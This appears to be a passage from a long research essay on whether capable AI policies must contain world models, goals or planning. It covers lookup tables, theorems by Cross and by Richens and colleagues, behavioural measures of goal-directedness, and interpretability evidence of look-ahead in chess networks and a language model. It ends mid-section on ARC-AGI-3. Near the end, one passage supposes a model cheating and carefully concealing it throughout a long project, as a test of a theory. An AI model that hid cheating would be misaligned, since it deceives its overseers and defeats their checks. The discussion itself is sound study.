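Performance alone can't guarantee any of this, because a table that lists the same actions as an agent passes too. Altair therefore adds a limit on length:

length(π) ≤ ℓ.

Suppose a panel beside the robot shows which doors are open that day. A building with nine rooms in a three-by-three grid has 12 doors, so the panel can show 2¹², or 4,096, patterns. A building with 100 rooms in a ten-by-ten grid has 180 doors and about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ patterns. A table needs separate rows for each pattern, but a route-finding program of a few dozen lines works in both buildings. A suitable ℓ therefore rules out the table but not the program.

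The twitching robot passes any reasonable length limit, because its program is a single instruction. It fails on performance, because it reaches the charger only if it starts there. A random-action policy is nearly as short and performs better. If the battery never runs out and the measure counts only whether the robot ever reaches the charger, random wandering succeeds in every building where a route exists. The performance measure has to penalise delay to exclude the random policy.

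A short program could also work out the best move for every situation, store the results, and look them up from then on, like a chess program that builds its own tablebase before its first game. It would act from a table and still stay within the length limit. But the search would be part of the program, so this case supports Altair's idea.

If ℓ is too small, no policy performs well, so Altair keeps it at least as large as the length of an ideal agent. A policy can achieve only finitely many levels of performance in a limited time, so a threshold that kept rising would eventually eliminate every policy. He therefore measures how far each policy falls short of the ideal. The hope is that the policies that pass the filter will need more agent structure as T grows, the allowed shortfall shrinks and ℓ falls. Someone could then use a trained model's size, running time and performance to calculate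 the least agent structure it must have.

Altair doesn't call this a conjecture yet, because he hasn't defined "agent structure" or most of the other terms. He would be equally excited by a proof that a policy with no agent structure could perform robustly well.

### A street of ever larger buildings

One can also exclude a table without limiting its length, by adding environments until it runs out of rows. Winter Cross proved a theorem along these lines during a fellowship at Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematics of agents. The programme *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists Cross's talk on the theorem for February 2026.

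On an imaginary street, the first building has one room, the second has 2 × 2 rooms, the third has 3 × 3, and so on, with every door open. A task consists of a building, a starting room and a target room that the robot must visit. The nth building has n² starting rooms and n² targets, so it has n⁴ tasks. A robot that always goes east succeeds only if the target is in its starting row and not west of the start, so it succeeds at n²(n + 1)/2 of these tasks.

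Now give a robot a table with perfect entries for the first ten buildings and "east" as the default action. These are the numbers of tasks at which different policies succeed:

| Policy | First 10 buildings | First 100 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a route to any target | 25,333 | 2,050,333,330 |
| Always goes east | 1,705 | 12,920,425 |
| Perfect table for ten buildings, then east | 25,333 | 12,944,053 |

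The table matches the route-finder at first, but over 100 buildings it does hardly better than always going east. The same must happen to any finite table. Its rows can mention only a finite number of tasks, say k, and it can succeed at no more than k of those. On every other task the robot never finds a matching row, so it repeats the default action throughout. Therefore

successes of the table ≤ k + successes of its default action.

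Because k stays fixed as the street gets longer, the table's successes either stay bounded or grow no faster than those of the constant policy that always takes the default action. A policy whose successes grow faster than those of every constant policy therefore can't be such a table.

Cross then assumes that the policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads the history and the task as a string of symbols. Each symbol moves it from one state to another, and the state it is in at the end determines the action. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

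1. Suppose the policy outgrows every constant policy, so it isn't a table.
2. If all but finitely many strings led to the same action, the policy would be a table with that action as its default. So at least two actions must each follow from infinitely many strings.
3. Take one of these actions. If the machine has s states, some string leading to that action has at least s symbols. While reading it, the machine must enter some state twice, so it goes round a loop.
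4. The same argument gives a loop on the way to the other action.

Cross describes these as two distinct cycles because they lead to different actions, but they can share the same ring of states. For example, a machine that alternates between two states has a single ring in its diagram, yet it gives one action for strings of even length and another for strings of odd length. In the machine for a table, by contrast, every sufficiently long string leads to the default action.

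A very simple machine is enough to satisfy the theorem. Suppose the last symbol is 1 if the target is further east than the robot and 0 if it isn't. A two-state machine can read this symbol and send the robot east after a 1 and south after a 0. The robot reaches every target to the south-east, directly south or directly east, as well as any target it starts on. Over 100 buildings, it completes 525,419,170 tasks, about a quarter of the total and about 40 times as many as a robot that always goes east.

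This machine has the two cycles, but it has no map, does no search, and uses only the last symbol of its input. It succeeds largely because the input coding already compares the robot's position with the target's. Cross's theorem allows any coding that gives different inputs different strings, so most of the computation the task requires can be done before the machine starts. Cross accepts that having the cycles falls far short of making a policy an agent.

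The theorem also applies only to an endless street. Any test covers a finite number of buildings, and some finite table matches the route-finder exactly on those buildings.

### Regulators and lamps

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem establishes much less than its title claims. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby call that policy a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system.

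The policy may assign the same action to every state. If the aim is to make it predictable whether the robot will change rooms, twitching in every room works perfectly, because the robot never changes rooms. On this interpretation, the twitching robot is a good regulator and therefore a model of the house. Wentworth also dismisses the good regulator theorem, because it only concerns behaviour.

Harwood, who worked out the size limit for tables, has also written about a more informative result that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd described in 2004. It compares blind policies, which act without observing the system, with sighted ones. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty, and its only control is a button that toggles it. A blind robot leaves the uncertainty at one bit whether or not it presses the button. A sighted robot can choose to press it only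 when the lamp is off, which guarantees that the lamp ends up on.

In general, a sighted policy can remove at most as much uncertainty as the best blind policy could, plus the number of bits its actions carry about the system's state. The sighted robot removes one bit more than the blind one, so its actions must carry at least one bit about the lamp. If the lamp had a separate "on" button, always pressing it would remove all the uncertainty without any information about the lamp. A policy therefore needs information about its surroundings only to the extent that no fixed action will do, and even then a table with two rows can supply it.

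### Recovering the odds of a sticking door

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that a policy which can achieve enough different goals must contain information about how its environment responds to actions. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.

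The policy receives a goal as well as a history. The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and a goal's depth is the number in the sequence. A goal can also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

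The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For some failure rate δ, it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

for every goal up to depth n. This is the regret bound. If the best possible policy would succeed eight times in ten and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. It doesn't have to obey any axioms about rational preferences.

Suppose the door between the hall and the study sticks, so that going south from the hall works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. Someone who knows the robot's policy but not the door can find out the odds by offering it goals with two alternatives:

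- stand still first, then get through the door at most k times in ten attempts;
- twitch first, then get through it more than k times in ten attempts.

After each attempt the robot must return to the hall and try again. Its first action commits it to one of the alternatives. With k = 8, the chance of getting through at most eight times is about 26%, so a perfect agent twitches. With k = 9, the chance of getting through at most nine times is about 65%, so it stands still. Dividing 9, the value of k at which its choice changes, by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.9 for the chance of getting through on a single attempt.

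The robot never has to make the attempts, because the questioner only needs to know the first action the robot would take for each value of k. Repeating the procedure for every room, action and result gives the probability of every possible move, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong value of k. If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

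√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal of ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps (reaching the hall and going south, then getting the required result) and the first action adds one. For a perfect agent and a door with p = 0.9, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.095. With 100 attempts, or depth 201, it is at most 0.03, and even for an agent with δ = 0.5 it is at most about 0.042. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information, though they can still be badly wrong, in relative terms, about very rare events.

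Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though every agent violated the regret bound by failing completely at some goals. But these agents had explicit world models and used them to plan, so the experiment tested whether one can recover a model from an agent's choices, not whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

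### Agents that need no world model

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, which Richens and colleagues call myopic. To maximise its chance of being in the study after one move, a robot in the hall only needs to know that going south is the best action, which is true whether the door opens nine times in ten or one time in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing even a perfect myopic policy doesn't narrow down any of the probabilities. In their proof, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

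The theorem is about general competence, so it also doesn't apply to a policy with a single fixed goal. The robot's original table would send it to the charger even if somebody asked it to visit the bedroom. The robot can be perfectly competent at reaching the charger without satisfying the regret bound for any wide set of goals.

The original proof assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent that always split its first choice evenly between the two alternatives would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and an observer could learn nothing about the door from its choices. To do better, an agent must favour the likelier alternative when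 the difference is large, and an observer can infer the odds from that preference.

In the extension, a robot can wander at random after its first step and still be optimal for these goals. The goals have no deadline, so the robot will eventually make all its attempts at the door, and wandering doesn't change the odds that any attempt succeeds. All the knowledge in its policy is therefore in the first action. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

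Cifuentes's version of the theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment, even if it has no idea which room it is in. The goals still refer to the actual rooms, so the agent must know the odds to choose well at the first step. It may also achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every room looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know anything about the doors. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each offering only two sequences of steps, are enough for agents that don't randomise.

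### A table that contains a world model

The theorem places no conditions on how an agent works inside, so it applies to tables. The rows that matter for the sticking door might look like this:

| Goal's value of k | Entry for the first action |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | twitch |
| 9 and 10 | stand still |

Anyone who reads these rows can estimate the odds of the door at 0.9. The robot itself makes no estimate.

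A table for every goal would be enormous. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. By his formula, the number of depth-two goals in the four-room house with six actions would be about 85 trillion digits long. The table could still be finite if δ is above zero. Some attempts take a very long time, but the chance of exceeding a step limit can be made as small as needed by raising the limit, so the table can leave out the longest histories and still satisfy the regret bound. The proof uses far fewer goals, and a table covering only those would already contain the odds of the door.

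So a large enough table meets the theorem's conditions, and the theorem correctly implies that the table contains a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The table has a world model in that broad sense, but not in Wentworth's, because it has no separate part that a search process could query.

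The theorem is also about many goals in one environment. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, a representation of what causes what. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in an environment that stays the same. Suppose two lights in a house always come on together. A robot can achieve any goal in the house as it stands without knowing which light triggers the other, but it needs that knowledge to adapt if an electrician disconnects one of them. A lookup table with rows for every such change could still list the right actions.

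### From a world model to a goal

A system can have a world model without having a goal, as Shah's knowledgeable twitching robot shows. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only answer questions, to avoid the dangers of agents. Richens and colleagues describe such systems as essentially world models.

The theorem can't show that a capable policy must have a goal of its own, because it assumes success at goals that somebody else provides and derives information about the environment from that success. It wouldn't apply to a policy that received no goals or ignored them. The twitching robot, for example, fails the regret bound because it has no chance of getting from the kitchen to the study when asked to, while a better policy is certain to get there.

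A world model makes it much easier to add a goal. Richens and colleagues point out that a planner with an accurate model can find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. An engineer could therefore extract the odds for every door from the table, give them to a planner, and get a robot that pursues goals the table has no rows for.

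## Can goal-directedness be measured, and how do these policies score?

A planner that uses the table's odds to reach the charger has a goal, but the table itself may not. The two robots can make exactly the same moves, so it isn't obvious how to measure the difference. Three groups of researchers have proposed formulas that score a policy's goal-directedness from its behaviour. All three start from Dennett's intentional stance.

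### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same system. A device description lists how the system responds to its inputs. An agent description names a goal and leaves the observer to work out which actions would serve it. Each kind of description assigns a probability to the behaviour that the observer has seen. If the observer starts with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

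P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions and D is its probability under the device descriptions.

Their test uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions have four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allow for mistakes. The device descriptions are small lookup tables, with a row for each combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Each table has 4 × 6 = 24 rows, so there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible tables.

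A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device with a probability of 1.00, to two decimal places. One that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent, at odds of more than 900 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was also classified as an agent, because few aimless routes would have reached the balloon at all. One that followed the walls was classified as a device, as one might expect from the wall-following robot in the maze. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another was classified as an agent only if the agent descriptions allowed the goal to change.

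After 100 random moves, the formula gave a probability of 0.92 to a device and 0.08 to an agent. Both kinds of description did worse than guessing each move uniformly, which would have given the sequence about 20 times the probability that the device descriptions gave it. The formula only compares these two kinds of description, so the high score for a device doesn't mean that a table describes random behaviour well.

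Suppose the twitching robot twitches 20 times in the kitchen, and the four possible goals are the four rooms. The device descriptions start by treating every mixture of the six actions as equally likely. After n twitches, they give the next twitch a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 6), which rises from 1/6 to 20/25, and the 20 probabilities multiply to 1 in 53,130. Among the agent descriptions, even the goal of being in the kitchen gives each twitch a probability of at most 1/4, because standing still or pushing against either outer wall would keep the robot there equally well. With an allowance for mistakes, that goal gives the 20 twitches a probability of about 1 in 23 trillion, so the robot is clearly a device.

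If the observer adds six more goals, one for performing each action as often as possible, the goal of twitching gives the sequence a probability of 1/21. Weighting the ten goals equally reduces this to 1/210. That is about 250 times the probability under the device descriptions, so the robot now counts as an agent, even though only the list of goals has changed and its behaviour is the same.

A lookup table with enough rows to take the triangle straight to a balloon would score the same as a planner that took the same route. Orseau and colleagues seem to accept this. They say there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards the part of AlphaGo that picks a move from the position without searching ahead, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than a description of all its weights. They also call the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on the observer's background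 knowledge.

### How much a goal helps prediction

Instead of comparing agents with devices, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than uniform guessing does. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of success that a policy could have at the goal, find the most random policy with that level of success.
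2. Among these model policies, choose the one that best predicts the real policy's actions.
3. Subtract the score that a uniform guess would get.

In symbols, for a model policy m,

score = the largest value, over all m, of the average of Σ [log₂ m(action) − log₂(1/number of actions)],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions and the average is over its actual behaviour. Including every level of success means that an incompetent agent can still count as goal-directed.

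Their simplest example is a mouse with a block of cheese to its left or right, which makes one choice between two directions. If it goes towards the cheese with probability p, the best model policy does the same, and the score in bits is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.5, the score is 0, since the goal doesn't help at all. For p = 0.9 it is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.53, and a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 1 bit into 0.69.)

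A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1. The formula measures how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeds or fails by accident, and consistent failure is no more likely to be accidental than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The same method works for the robot in the kitchen. Suppose every door is open and the robot takes two actions. There are 36 possible sequences, so a uniform guess gives each a probability of 1/36. Two of them end at the charger, and the hypothesis that the robot is pursuing the charger gives each of those two a probability of 1/2. A planner that goes east and then south to the charger therefore scores log₂ 18 = 4.17 bits. For the twitching robot, the best hypothesis about the charger is that the robot avoids it. 34 of the 36 sequences avoid the charger, so the score is log₂(36/34)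 = 0.08 bits.

The scores change if the observer considers other utility functions:

| Policy | Utility for ending at the charger | Any utility over rooms | Any utility over its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (east, then south) | 4.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Lookup table with the same moves | 4.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Twitching robot | 0.08 | 1.17 | 5.17 |
| Random-action policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible score is log₂ 36 = 5.17. The planner reaches it in the second column because a utility function that ranks the hall above the bedroom picks out its exact route. For the twitching robot, the best-fitting utility function over rooms rewards staying in the kitchen, which 16 of the sequences achieve. If the utility function can also reward actions such as twitching, the twitching robot scores as high as the planner, and so does any randomly drawn table. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge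 that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. To avoid this problem, they propose measuring goal-directedness towards variables that exclude actions, such as the robot's location.

The random-action policy scores 0 in every column because no model can predict uniformly random choices better than a uniform guess. It is the only policy in the table whose score doesn't depend on the choice of utility function.

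### Results from a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one top corner and must reach the other, with a cliff along the top row between them. Three times in ten, wind pushes the agent an extra square towards the cliff.

In the first experiment, the policies usually took the best action but chose at random with probability ε. The researchers scored each policy in two ways, first with the environment's actual reward as the goal, and then with whichever utility function over squares a neural network could find that best explained the behaviour:

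| ε | Score with the actual reward | Score with the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy approaches random action. The gap between the columns is more surprising, since a policy with ε = 0.1 still does the right thing about nine times in ten. One likely reason is that the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a policy that errs at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour, so the actual reward is a poor predictor of its errors.

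The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. Measured with the actual reward, the score fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four. More policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. When the utility function was left open, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained this better than the full one. For the one-square goal, the search over utility functions found a score of only 34.3, lower than the 37.8 from the actual reward. The search can evidently miss the best explanation, and MacDermott and colleagues describe its result as a lower bound.

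### How many rewards favour a policy

A measure can also ask whether a policy is the kind that rewards tend to produce. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, imagine two ways of drawing a policy. One draws a reward function at random and takes an optimal policy for it, while the other draws a policy uniformly from all those available. The score of a policy π is

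G(π) = P(π | reward-based sampling) / P(π | uniform sampling).

A score of 1 is neutral, and a policy that is optimal for unusually many reward functions scores higher.

The four-room house is small enough for an exact calculation. A policy here lists one of six actions for each room, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 policies. If each room has an independent random reward and the robot is very patient, the optimal policy goes straight to the best room from the two rooms next to it, takes the better of two routes from the opposite corner, and stays in the best room by any of four actions. With four possible best rooms, 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 policies can be optimal. If the robot breaks ties at random, each of these has probability 1/32 and scores 1,296/32 = 40.5, and the other 1,264 policies score 0.

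The policy that takes the robot to the charger by the hall and waits there scores 40.5. The score is the same whether a planner or a stored table produces the actions, because the definition treats every policy as a list of actions. The twitching robot scores 0 because, although twitching works as a way to stay in the best room, the robot would also stay in the other three. A randomly drawn table scores 40.5 about one time in 40 and otherwise 0. The random-action policy has no score, because the definition covers only policies that always take the same action in the same room.

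The twitching robot scores higher if the random rewards attach to each action in each room. If the robot cares only about its next reward, every policy is equally likely to be optimal, so every policy scores 1. As the robot becomes more patient, the score for constant twitching falls back towards 0, because the robot could usually gain by moving to a room where some action earns a higher reward. If the rewards attach to whole histories, every policy scores 1 however patient the robot is. In these cases, rewarding actions raises the twitching robot only to a neutral score, whereas it made the robot look like an agent under the other two measures. The ratio depends on how many reward functions make a policy optimal, so one function designed to fit that policy makes little difference.

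Nobody can list all the reward functions for a larger environment, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on equal numbers of policies of each kind. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from reward-based sampling, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p). They generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The best predictor of a policy's score was how often it stayed put, and policies that did so more often scored lower. Policies that visited states with more exits scored higher. Both results fit the twitching robot's score of 0 in the house.

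The method did less well in environments with no particular structure. There, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were nearly all different, so they looked much like uniformly drawn ones. With the features they had, the classifiers also couldn't distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards, which attach to only a few states or moves, from those trained on rewards everywhere. Xu and Rivera had hoped to make this distinction. Sparse rewards are simpler and so seem closer to what people mean by a goal.

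### When the planner and the table part ways

On all three measures, a table that copies a planner scores the same as the planner, because each formula uses only the probabilities of actions. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their score also depends on the situations used to measure it, and suggest measuring it again after changing the environment.

This can distinguish a planner from a short table. With the door between the hall and the study shut, only one two-move sequence reaches the charger. A planner that can see which doors are open takes that route and scores log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits, while the original four-line policy scores log₂(36/35) = 0.04 bits. A table with added rows for the shut door would match the planner again.

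Newer behavioural measures have the same limitation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities, on a scale from 0 (random performance) to 1 (full use). This separates effort from skill better than the earlier measures do, because an agent that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes simpler measures, such as the share of runs that end at the goal and the share of actions that are optimal, and a lookup table with the right entries would score perfectly on both.

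### A goal for every fixed policy

The second limit is that the twitching robot's score depends on which utilities the observer allows. Banning utilities over actions removes this limit only if the observer also assumes that the robot is right about its surroundings. Otherwise, the observer could still explain the twitching by supposing that the robot wants to be in the study and wrongly believes that twitching will take it there.

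*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) lets the observer choose a system's supposed beliefs and goals together. It represents both with an imaginary environment in which a success signal may or may not occur at each step. This environment needn't resemble the real one. The system's behaviour counts as rational if no other policy would have a higher chance of at least one success in the imaginary environment.

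Every policy is rational in this sense, because the observer can always imagine an environment where nothing the system does affects its success. Requiring the policy to be the only optimal one excludes these trivial cases. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, they imagine an environment in which a single departure from that policy makes success impossible. A mixture of different actions can't be the only optimal policy, for the reason Icard gave about tossing coins.

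The twitching robot, the randomly drawn table and the perfect chess table all pass this test, and the random-action policy fails it. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, and cite *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues, as one such attempt. That method can still be useful, because it compares how well different descriptions predict behaviour, while the theorem concerns only whether a description is possible. But the theorem does mean that the method must rely on its restrictions on goals and beliefs to exclude the twitching robot.

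McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet tell a natural attribution from a contrived one, and they doubt that it will often be useful to explain a real system by its belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that including limits on memory or computing power will make the distinction possible. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), shows that such limits can change which policies qualify. Among policies without memory, one that randomises can be the only optimal choice, much as tossing a coin was best for the robot with a broken sensor.

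### Are the scores objective?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. This objection seems weak, because if nothing the mouse does can bring it cheese, its movements are no evidence about whether it wants any, and 0 is a reasonable score in that case.

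Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger point is that behaviour may not reveal precisely which goal an agent has. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese at all, or just an end to its hunger, and it might behave identically in each case. In CliffWorld, for example, a narrow goal explained the agent's behaviour better than the wider goal for which its policy was optimal. Goals are even harder to identify when agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese, predicting either one requires assumptions about how it expects the other to behave, and the methods Rajcic and Søgaard consider quickly require too much computation to be practical.

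They conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the model somebody has chosen for it. The twitching robot, for example, scores 0.08, 1.17 or 5.17 bits depending on the utilities considered. Still, two observers who agree on the environment and the utilities will calculate the same score. A low score for utilities over rooms means that none of those goals predicts the robot's actions well.

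### Measuring from the inside

The obvious way to distinguish a planner from a table that copies it is to look at how each one works. Xu and Rivera took a first step by training a classifier on the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, a language model. The classifier could distinguish versions of the model trained on a few randomly chosen pieces of each text from versions trained on every piece. But it detected a difference in training, and it is unclear whether training on only a few pieces made the model any more goal-directed.

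Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained further classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because networks can realise the same goal in many different ways. The experiment is only weak evidence about planners, because sorting data points is hardly pursuing a goal and a network's weights may be harder to interpret than its activity while it works.

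*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a more principled test. The observer tries to match each internal state of a machine with a set of beliefs about its surroundings, then checks whether those beliefs update correctly with each new observation and whether the machine acts optimally given those beliefs and some goal. A thorough enough lookup table would seem to pass even this test. Its internal state is the list of everything it has observed, and the observer can match each list with the beliefs a rational agent would hold after seeing the same things. If the rows contain a planner's actions, the table will also act optimally given those beliefs, although it never uses them to choose an action.

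## Are trained AI systems more like lookup tables or more like goal-pursuing agents?

The dispute applies to real systems such as large language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They don't write its responses by hand or give it an explicit planner.

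No language model is strictly a lookup table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers can respond to any of them, but it could not store a separate response for each. People who compare language models to lookup tables mean that the models succeed by matching new text to patterns from their training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says this view treats the models as real-world approximations of Block's conversation machine. *Against LLM Reductionism* argues that the comparison is partly right but wrongly suggests that the models can only memorise.

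Simple patterns can match many of a language model's predictions. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, rules based on short sequences of tokens matched a model's top prediction up to 79% of the time on a collection of very simple stories called TinyStories. But the researchers chose the best-fitting rule for each prediction afterwards, and they call the result a description of the model, not an explanation.

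### What the lookup-table accounts predict

Tom Cunningham's unfinished draft *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* claims that a language model can do a task if and only if its training included similar enough tasks. On this view, a task's rarity, relative to its difficulty, matters more for models than for people. Cunningham's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. Someone who plays chess should be nearly as good at chmess, while a typical model should be far worse, because its skill comes largely from imitation.

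A model can still do a rare task if it can break the task into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia. This may also explain why long tasks are difficult. If one subtask in 20 is too rare for the model, it will complete 95% of tasks with one subtask, but only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of tasks with 20.

The theory is hard to refute because it makes an exception for tasks that break into common parts. Whenever a model succeeds at something new, a defender can say that the parts were familiar. Defenders would have to specify in advance which parts count as common before they could derive a risky prediction from the theory. A model that played chmess as well as chess, without having seen any chmess, would be strong evidence against the theory.

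Another account holds that a network contains a vast number of small circuits, each performing a few steps of computation. The circuits overlap, which lets the network hold far more of them than it otherwise could. On this account, the model is like a giant lookup table with a short program in each row. It would do hard tasks by chaining these programs together, without any part of it comparing plans by their outcomes.

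If this account is right, we would expect a model whose first attempt fails to try another stock strategy, and only rarely to use the details of the failure to invent a new one. We would also expect any cheating to be opportunistic, not hidden or part of a larger plan. A model that carefully concealed its cheating throughout a long project, or revised its plan in light of exactly what went wrong, would be evidence against the account.

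Even if the circuits are shallow, the whole system may not be. Logic gates are about as shallow as circuits can be, and enough of them together can implement any computer program. Many current models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can perform many more steps in sequence than a single pass through the network allows.

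### A chess network that looks ahead

Chess is a good place to test whether a policy that runs no explicit search might do something like search internally. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on ten million chess games. Stockfish, a chess program that searches many moves ahead, had scored the possible moves in each position, and the network learned to predict the scores. It played by choosing the move with the best predicted score, and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

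Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so the network can't have relied on a stored list of positions. The network is consistent with Garrabrant's conjecture that agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like architecture somewhere, because its training data came from a program that searches.

Erik Jenner and colleagues, also in 2024, studied the network that proposes moves for another program, Leela Chess Zero. They used a probe, which is a small model trained to extract a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. In positions with one clearly best line of play, the probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also found that directly altering the network's activity at the squares involved in later moves disrupted its choice of the current move unusually badly, which suggests that the network was using information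 about those later moves.

This is some kind of look-ahead, but a single line stood out in each position, and the result doesn't show that the network compares many lines as Stockfish does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites later reports of similar planning in other kinds of network. A policy that answers in a single pass may therefore still plan.

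### Choosing the rhyme first

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) also reports planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted the feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

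The model was therefore choosing the earlier words partly because of the word they had to lead to, and it chose different ones when the researchers changed that word. This is goal-directed behaviour on a very small scale, since the goal lasts for only one line of verse.

Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* treats the circuits that Anthropic found as proof that the model isn't just a giant lookup. They are evidence against the idea that it matches stored pieces of text. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes another finding, that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits. A table of text would need separate rows for each language. But in the second lookup-table account, models already consist of circuits. One circuit might produce a candidate rhyme and others might guide the line towards it, all within a few steps. The findings are also consistent with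 Cunningham's theory, because rhyming couplets are common in training data.

### Games without instructions

Tasks that are new to a model test Cunningham's theory more directly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games.

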